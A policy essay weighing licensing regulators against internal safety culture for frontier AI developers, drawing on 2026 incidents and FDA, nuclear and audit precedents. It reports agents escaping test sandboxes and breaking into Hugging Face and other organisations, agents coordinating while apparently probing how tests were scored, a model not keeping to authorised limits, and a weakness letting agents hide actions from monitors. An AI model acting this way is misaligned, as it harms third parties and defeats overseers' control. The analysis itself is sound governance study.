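| European Commission | Mostly after, though it must hear about models in development | Yes, within the EU, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Both | No, but the state can seek penalties | Yes |
| White House accord | Both | No | Partly, since it covers training |
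| British and American government testers | Usually before | No | Only if the developer agrees |

The testers in the last row work for the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They examine some models by agreement with the companies, so they are outside advisers. If they object to a model, the developer can heed the objection, as Naval Reactors often did with the NRC's, or release the model anyway.

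As of December 2026, several bodies can embarrass a frontier developer and a few can fine it. Only the European Commission has an explicit power to take a model off the market, and neither the US federal government nor the EU requires a company to get approval before releasing one.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

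METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

The order of events is a problem for the culture view. An organisation that watches its experiments closely should notice thousands of unauthorised messages before a victim notices a break-in. Naval Reactors recorded even a student pulling the wrong fuses. OpenAI had far more conspicuous evidence on its own machines, but took about four days after Hugging Face's announcement to establish that its agents were responsible.

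Anthropic then looked for the same problem in its own tests, apparently because of OpenAI's incident. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases where its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic announced the cases at the end of July, but they went back to April, so it hadn't known about them for about three months. By the end of September it had reported a fourth case, according to Mascellino.

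Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, another 140,000 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one more. Developers run enough tests that failures this rare will keep happening unless somebody fixes the cause. The rate in ordinary use is probably different, because these tests measured hacking ability.

At a special meeting of the AI Office's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations. Punto Informatico lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

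The companies' openness with regulators is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July cases before making them public, and in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* an official described this as voluntary. But the AI Office later found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

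She also gave a reason that doesn't involve concealment, which is that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Westrum's scale of organisations doesn't really cover this problem, because somebody has to notice bad news before anyone can pass it on, and here the agents may be the only witnesses.

### What the companies stopped

Nobody ordered the developers to stop anything in 2026, but they did stop several things.

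On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

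OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause also covered internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown faults, including one in a compression tool that many other companies use, and OpenAI reported the faults to the software's maintainers.

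Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series because of safety and security concerns.

| What the developer did | What came before it | Who found the problem |
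|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some training environments (announced 31 August) | Break-ins at three organisations, from April onwards | Anthropic, in a review that followed OpenAI's incident |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use for 11 days (from 20 September) | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | OpenAI |
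| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Internal tests, on dates it hasn't made public | OpenAI |
| Meta delayed a Muse model (disclosed by 15 September) | Safety and security concerns that it hasn't specified | Meta, on its own account |

The table shows some improvement at OpenAI. In July an outsider noticed the problem, whereas in September the company noticed it and stopped the same day. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the September one was much smaller, so it may have been easier to deal with. Still, this is what we would expect if OpenAI had learned something.

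The table can't show how often the developers should have stopped and didn't. A company that finds a worrying result and releases the model anyway has no reason to say so. We only have the cases in which the safety staff prevailed, or at least those the company was willing to disclose.

Most of these decisions fit Hudson's reactive stage, because they came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic could have reviewed its 140,000 runs in May, a few weeks after the first break-in, but did so after a competitor's models had been in the news. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, because the tests apparently found the fault before the model harmed anybody.

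### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. The new version drops an earlier pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at other companies.

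The gatekeeper view seems to predict this. A company can drop a voluntary pledge whenever it wants, but Merck couldn't respond to a competitor's new painkiller by announcing that it no longer needed the FDA's approval.

Anthropic's condition for stopping, that its rivals aren't about to overtake it, suggests that competition may keep a company going even when its staff take the danger seriously. Better attitudes inside one company wouldn't change that, but a rule that applied to all the competitors at once might. This is a stronger argument for regulation than the claim that AI companies don't care about safety.

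Anthropic paused some of its work in August, six months after it had dropped the pledge. Written promises may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, since a company can break a promise it has made or show restraint it hasn't promised. An honest company might also prefer to withdraw a promise it expects to break. But the August measures lasted weeks and covered the riskier training environments, whereas the old pledge was about stopping development altogether. The measures therefore don't show whether Anthropic would make that larger sacrifice.

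### Four explanations of the same events

The case for culture is stronger than the break-ins suggest. OpenAI gave up a product launch in the middle of a race, which pessimists such as Raemon doubted a lab would do. The September pause also stopped internal deployment, which European law may not cover. Earlier in the year, OpenAI let two critics, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, carry out a pilot review of its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Naval Reactors similarly asked the NRC for reviews it could have avoided.

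However, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they hadn't verified the fixes. Under a licensing regulator, the company would have had to satisfy someone else first, which can take much longer. At the FDA, Kelsey had been asking Merrell for better evidence on thalidomide for about 14 months when news of the drug's harms arrived from Germany. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. That may have been long enough to fix the problems, but the people who made that judgment also wanted to resume training.

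The events of 2026 also raise some difficulty for the gatekeeper view. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations happened during tests, so a regulator that only decided whether a model could go on sale would have acted too late to prevent them. Unlike a drug, an AI agent can hurt the public while it is still in the laboratory, if the laboratory has an internet connection. A licensing scheme would therefore have to cover training and testing, as the FDA's has covered human trials since 1963. This would be far more intrusive than approving products, and it is a separate question whether officials could make such judgements competently.

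The third view, that outside pressure and internal culture produce each other, fits the events fairly well. Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI's disclosure apparently led Anthropic to search its records, much as one utility's accident led the others to examine their own reactors. Outside investigators then told the public more about what had happened at OpenAI. By this account, the developers improved because other people were watching, even though none of those people had the power to deny them permission for anything.

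Doubters would say that there is no good safety record to explain. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, but the number recorded depends on who has looked for them, as it did with the errors in Edmondson's hospitals. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations might mean that its agents behave unusually badly, or that it searched more thoroughly than its competitors. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have checked.

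### Was anybody really unsupervised?

A defender of regulation could object that 2026 wasn't a test of culture, because developers face plenty of outside pressure even if they don't need a licence. The Commission was sending them questions, and Virkkunen noted in November that several American states were also investigating. A company whose agents break into another organisation's computers can expect legal action. Customers have reason to worry too, since few businesses would want to give an agent access to their files if it might attack a third party.

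The timing makes this plausible. OpenAI announced its August pause about two weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, and by September the whole industry was under scrutiny. But the pause also came about a month after an embarrassing break-in, so the timing fits other explanations equally well. There is no good evidence about which mattered most to the people who decided to pause.

If outside pressure deserves the credit, that doesn't clearly strengthen the case for a licensing regulator, because companies already face questions, lawsuits and unhappy customers without one. Those pressures seem to have been enough to produce short pauses and at least one cancelled release, but they didn't make OpenAI and Anthropic set up their tests securely beforehand, even though both companies knew they were testing models' ability to hack.

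These pressures also work best when the harm is visible and falls on someone other than the developer. Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked and said so. Customers will notice if a product ignores their instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, much as American utilities had a commercial reason to reduce automatic shutdowns.

It would be stronger evidence of internal culture if a developer gave up something useful that no outsider could see. For example, a company might stop using a model that greatly speeds up its own research and has never attacked anyone, because its safety staff have concerns they can't yet prove. The company would lose its lead by stopping, and no customer or victim would complain if it continued. OpenAI showed in September that it can stop using its frontier models internally for 11 days, but it had just caught one of them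 on the internet and expected to start again soon.

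## Whether a gatekeeper could judge frontier AI

A regulator with the power to refuse a frontier model would still have to know when to refuse. The FDA can usually judge a drug, partly because drugs and drug companies have features that make them easier to regulate. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed six conditions that drug approval relies on and doubted that frontier AI met enough of them. They also thought this could change, and by the end of 2026 it partly had.

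### Six conditions

A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve. A drug application concerns one molecule, and patients later buy the same molecule the company tested. An AI model is harder to identify because its developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or relax its filters without renaming it. Companies also run research versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a favourable finding about the public version can therefore be accurate but give a misleading picture of the company.

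The attack on Hugging Face made this problem look worse than it had in 2024. The agents coordinated their actions, so a regulator who had tested one agent alone might have found nothing wrong.

Identifying the firms is much easier. Drug companies come forward because they want patents and permission to sell, and frontier developers are few because training costs so much. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Carpenter and Ezell worried that cheaper training would allow many smaller organisations to enter the field. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can modify it. A regulator could license the original developer but would struggle to keep track of everyone with a copy.

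The tests are the weakest point. Drug regulators don't know every possible harm, but they know where to look for most of them. For example, they know that many medicines strain the liver, how to measure the damage and how it affects a patient. AI regulators would have to think of harms that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

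Developers can now at least run very large numbers of tests. Anthropic's 140,000 test runs far outnumber the patients in most drug trials. But even if every run had been clean, by the rule of three a model doing a million tasks a day (an invented figure) could still go wrong about 20 times a day. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to behave better during tests than it does afterwards.

Officials also need to see that testing has taken place. Companies can hardly hide a drug trial from the FDA, because trials involve hospitals, outside statisticians and official registration. AI companies can test in private, and most outside evaluators work under confidential contracts. Carpenter and Ezell considered several ways a regulator might know less than the developer. Events in 2026 showed that the developer might not know enough either. A rule forcing Anthropic to hand over everything it knew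 wouldn't have helped before the company discovered the break-ins by its own models.

A gatekeeper also needs to be able to see development. Few people could sell a secret medicine on a large scale, because insurers wouldn't pay for it. Software is easier to hide, and critics whom Hatz reviewed think this is one reason nuclear rules transfer badly to AI. But frontier training needs huge data centres, whose owners could notice it and tell a regulator. European law now also requires developers to notify the Commission about their most advanced models. Officials are therefore more likely than in 2024 to know that a model exists, though they may not know what its developer is using it for.

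Finally, approval works better when other institutions support it. Doctors decide who gets a drug, and hospitals and insurers keep records. Nobody comparable stands between an AI model and most of its users. Banking regulators rely instead on a large staff. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, probably only a few hundred people in the world worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025.

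Frontier AI therefore meets the condition about firms fairly well and the one about testing methods badly. But drugs didn't meet all the conditions at first either. The 1906 drug law let the American government remove products from the market but not veto new ones, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside the FDA's powers. The law itself created some of the conditions, such as the official category of an "investigational new drug".

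The poor fit is a reason to expect an AI regulator to do its job badly for some years, and perhaps to give it narrower powers at first, but not to think the job is impossible. Learning slowly is risky because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from. Congress was able to fix drug law after sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, but it might not have the same opportunity after a much larger disaster.

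### Three gates for one model

Suppose a company is developing an agent that writes and tests software. The company trains the agent on its own computers for several months, has its engineers use it for six weeks, and then puts it on sale. A regulator could require permission at any of these stages.

At a training gate, the company would need permission before the model practised or took tests with powerful tools. It would have to explain how it had cut the test computers off from the internet, who was watching them and how quickly those people could stop a run. At an internal-use gate, it would have to show that the model followed its instructions and that staff could see what it was doing. At a release gate, it would have to show that the product was safe enough to release to customers, including those who wanted to misuse it.

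| Problem in 2026 | Training gate | Internal-use gate | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Might have prevented it | Too late | Too late |
| Anthropic's models entered outside systems after a mistake in setting up tests | Good chance of preventing it | Too late | Too late |
| An OpenAI research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Might have prevented it | Too late | Too late |
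| OpenAI's agents could have hidden actions from its internal monitors | Might have found it | Good chance of finding it | Unlikely to find it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Too early to judge | Might have found it | Good chance of finding it, but OpenAI had already shelved the model |

These are judgements about what a competent regulator could have done, and a careless one might have missed all five. Even a competent regulator would have been too late to catch three of them at a release gate.

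Permission to begin human trials is therefore a better model for AI than permission to sell a drug. When the FDA permits a trial, it doesn't yet know whether the drug is safe, so it has to judge the plan for the experiment. An AI regulator deciding whether to permit training could similarly check that the experiment was contained, without having to predict how the model would behave among millions of customers. The case for this check is in one way stronger than for drugs, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of an experiment, as patients in a trial do.

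Containment is also easier to check than safety in general. An inspector who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 140,000 test runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three break-ins. But the test computers were connected to the internet when they weren't supposed to be, and an engineer could have checked for that before the first run.

The check would sometimes be harder. In September, OpenAI had agents attack their own restricted environments, and the agents found faults nobody had known about. An inspector might therefore approve an environment that a capable model could escape. Officials also couldn't approve 140,000 runs one at a time. They would have to approve a general plan, as the FDA does for a trial with thousands of patients, then inspect some of the work and stop it if something went wrong.

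It is harder to say when a developer should need approval during training. At the start there is no finished model to test, and by the end the model may have spent months using tools. Drug trials face a similar problem, so they start with a few people and add more as evidence accumulates. A developer could likewise keep a new model on sealed computers, then let a few staff use it, then the whole company. Carpenter and Ezell raised the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for some later modifications or for running the data centre itself. They also pointed out that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. The risk of theft is another reason for a regulator to get involved before a model is for sale.

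### The FDA meets generative AI

The FDA already has to judge some products that contain generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's device centre has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but most aren't generative. A program that looks for tumours in a scan does one job, whereas a medical chatbot accepts any question, may answer the same one in different ways and can change after approval.

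On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper about such devices. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" test inspired by how hospitals and licensing boards judge doctors, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device would first take something like an exam, with standard tasks that measure its medical knowledge, communication and whether it behaves safely. The company would then have to confirm the results under more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device works on real cases but its answers don't affect anyone's care.

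The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease needs less scrutiny than one that tells a patient whether to go to hospital. This distinction is harder to draw for generative AI, because a chatbot can begin with general information and move toward telling the user what to do as the conversation goes on.

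Much of this could help an AI regulator, and shadow deployment would suit an internal-use gate particularly well. But the FDA has the advantage of judging a finished device for a stated purpose, and most frontier models have no stated purpose. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the manufacturer must evaluate the device, not the general-purpose model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model for device makers to cite in their applications. But the model may change after the device is on sale, perhaps without the device maker's involvement, so the FDA also wants ideas about how manufacturers should detect such changes.

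The most important question for the FDA is whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Doing so makes some sense for a product that keeps changing. But drug companies have often left promised studies unfinished after approval, so an AI regulator that took this approach would need a way to enforce the monitoring. It could, for example, issue a licence that expires unless the company produces the monitoring results.

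The trade may not happen even for medical devices. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) recalled that the device centre had suggested something similar before but, in her experience, had been reluctant to do it. She also noted that the agency had not discussed how a company should set the requirements that determine a pass mark, a question she thought should arguably come before those of risk and testing.

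The FDA stresses on the web page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it isn't proposing any change in policy, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It took comments until 19 October. Covington notes that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive. If an agency with this much experience needs years to decide how to test a medical chatbot, a new regulator would probably need longer to learn to judge a general-purpose model.

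### Five ways to check a developer

People have proposed several kinds of oversight, which differ most in who pays, what the checker can see and whether it can forbid anything.

| Design | Who pays | What the checker can see | Can it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Whatever the law lets it demand | Yes |
| Independent auditor | Now mostly developers and charities, but insurers or an industry levy could | Anything from a customer's view to nearly everything | No, unless the law requires a good audit |
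| Safety case | The developer writes it, and somebody must pay for the review | The developer's argument and evidence | Only if a board or regulator makes its decision depend on it |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer or a shared fund | Daily work, including internal use | Usually not, but it can raise the alarm early |
| Protected internal authority | The developer, from a separate budget | Nearly everything | Yes, as long as the board supports it |

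The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed licensing modelled on the FDA, under which general-purpose models should be "safe before sale". Carpenter cites the proposal as an early explicit version of the idea. The slogan describes a gate at release, but a licence could also cover the earlier gates. Licensing is the only one of the five designs that gives an outside body the power to refuse by itself.

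*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks or months and focuses on one system. The next takes at least several months and includes internal documents and interviews with staff. At the third level, auditors would stay for years with full access to the models and could look into anything that worried them. The fourth is meant to detect a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. When the proposal came out in January 2026, auditors had tried only the lowest level, and the top two weren't yet practical.

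Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company for long periods, resemble the third level. They could notice a change in a model's tools or permissions that an annual audit would miss. Naval Reactors kept field offices at its contractors' sites for much the same reason, but the officials there could stop the work. An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation may hesitate to annoy it.

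A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one in which the developer must show that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds, so the developer bears the burden of proof, as a drug company does with the FDA. Showing such a low risk from experience would take about 30 million model-years without a disaster, which no developer could accumulate, so the case has to rest mostly on reasoning.

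In that sketch, the developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument is harder to make about hacking now that models have broken into real companies without anyone asking them to, so developers increasingly have to argue that their safeguards will work. Buhl and colleagues also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries think they do. Critics worry that a long, well-organised document gives people false confidence.

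The remaining design gives more power to people inside the company. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined the group that advised OpenAI's leaders on dangerous models. At the time, its members were appointed by the chief executive, rotated every year and had no protection from removal. The board relied on this group to learn about risks, so the chief executive controlled the people who were supposed to help the board check him.

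Caputo recommended protecting the members from removal, having the board ratify their appointments and paying for their work from a separate fund. This would make them more like the engineers who hold technical authority under SUBSAFE, though those engineers can also refuse exceptions. But such arrangements can be fragile. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and within days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Caputo concluded that outside regulation would still be necessary.

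These designs can support each other. For example, a regulator could require a safety case and rely on embedded evaluators to check whether it matched what was happening inside the company. But combining the designs wouldn't create a veto if nobody involved already had one.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing doubt that anyone can measure the risks well enough to grant or refuse a licence. An official might reject a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one because it passed a meaningless test. Supporters can reply that a regulator only has to notice poor evidence, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. That reply works if the company could eventually produce better evidence. If no available test can show that a model is safe, demanding proof amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine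 the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule. The objection about measuring risk has less force against a training gate that mainly checks containment.

Expertise in frontier AI is scarce outside the companies that develop it. At the end of 2025, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, while Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group as the developers, who can usually pay more. But officials may not need to know how to build a model to spot a weak argument for its safety. An AI regulator could start with a few companies and a narrow question. It shouldn't make up for a shortage of experts by letting developers' employees approve their own company's work, as the FAA did with Boeing.

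Every design in the table that involves outsiders risks capture. When it announced its discussion paper, the FDA (2026) said the effort fitted the administration's priority of using AI to bring new medical products to market faster. Wanting useful devices is reasonable, but the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and that combination did not work well. Governments could give licensing to an agency with no duty to promote AI. They could also limit how quickly staff move between the agency and the companies, though this would make it even harder to recruit experts.

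Delay would do more harm in AI than in most fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a system as frontier only if its performance is within a year of the best available, so a model reviewed for as long as thalidomide was might no longer be frontier by the time it was approved. People might also die while a useful system awaited approval, as with beta-blockers. The best response is to check containment quickly and reserve longer reviews for models that can do something new and dangerous. The FDA already lets some device makers agree in advance on the kinds of changes they can make without a new application. Deadlines are a more doubtful solution because they may have made the FDA's reviews less effective.

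Licensing may be harder for small companies to afford than for large ones, and a start-up that can't pay for a review might never launch its product. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AI regulation was essential, and libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea of an FDA for AI. They might understandably suspect an industry leader who asks for rules. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work better with only a few firms, which would give the regulator an interest in a concentrated industry too. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would exempt most start-ups, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a review. But someone would have to keep moving the threshold as the technology improved.

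Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. If one country required permission to train a model, companies could train it elsewhere. Drug regulation offers some reassurance, because Europe moved towards stricter American standards over time instead of undercutting them. But that comparison mostly applies to sales. The FDA can keep a foreign drug off the American market wherever it was made, and an AI regulator could do the same with a foreign model by requiring approval before release. It couldn't easily stop a foreign company from running a test abroad in which a model broke into American computers. The gate that best fits the events of 2026 would have to apply before testing, so it would need the most cooperation from other countries.

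One proposal in Hatz's review, called "Chips for Peace", would have participating countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that don't take part. This could make moving abroad less attractive for developers, but countries left out might see it as a way to protect America's lead. A country could also regulate its own companies first and accept some loss of speed. Whether that is wise depends on how large its lead is and how much it fears a rival's models compared with its own.

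### What each side would do

Gatekeeper-first advocates would have governments pass a licensing law that covers dangerous training and internal use as well as sales. The regulator would be able to demand records, enter company premises and stop a training run, and it would be funded by taxes or a levy on the whole industry. Developers would have to apply for permission early and prove their claims. Until such a law existed, developers could make their promises harder to break, for instance by signing contracts that let an outside body stop a run. These advocates should worry most about a regulator that cannot understand what it approves.

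Culture-first advocates would have a developer give its safety engineers the power to refuse exceptions, protect them from dismissal and keep their pay independent of launch dates. Like Naval Reactors, the developer would also record small failures carefully and ask for criticism it could avoid. Governments would mostly protect whistleblowers and help companies share incident reports. They could also pay for independent assessments of companies' safety cultures. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known explicit examples of such assessments at the end of 2025. The obvious difficulty is that a company's leaders may not want any of these measures.

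Advocates of a combined approach want developers to write safety plans, outsiders to examine them, and governments to enforce the resulting plans. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments begin mainly with broad principles, because officials know too little to write detailed rules. It also recommended that regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply those principles. Governments would build expertise and make the rules more specific as they learned. A developer might have to show a regulator its containment plan before a risky test, while its own technical authority and an embedded evaluator checked that staff followed it.

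This is more practical than waiting for a complete licensing system, but a company could use a promising internal programme to justify postponing the outside checks indefinitely. Governments could reduce that danger by setting a legal date after which risky training would need a licence, whether or not the companies thought their own arrangements were good enough.
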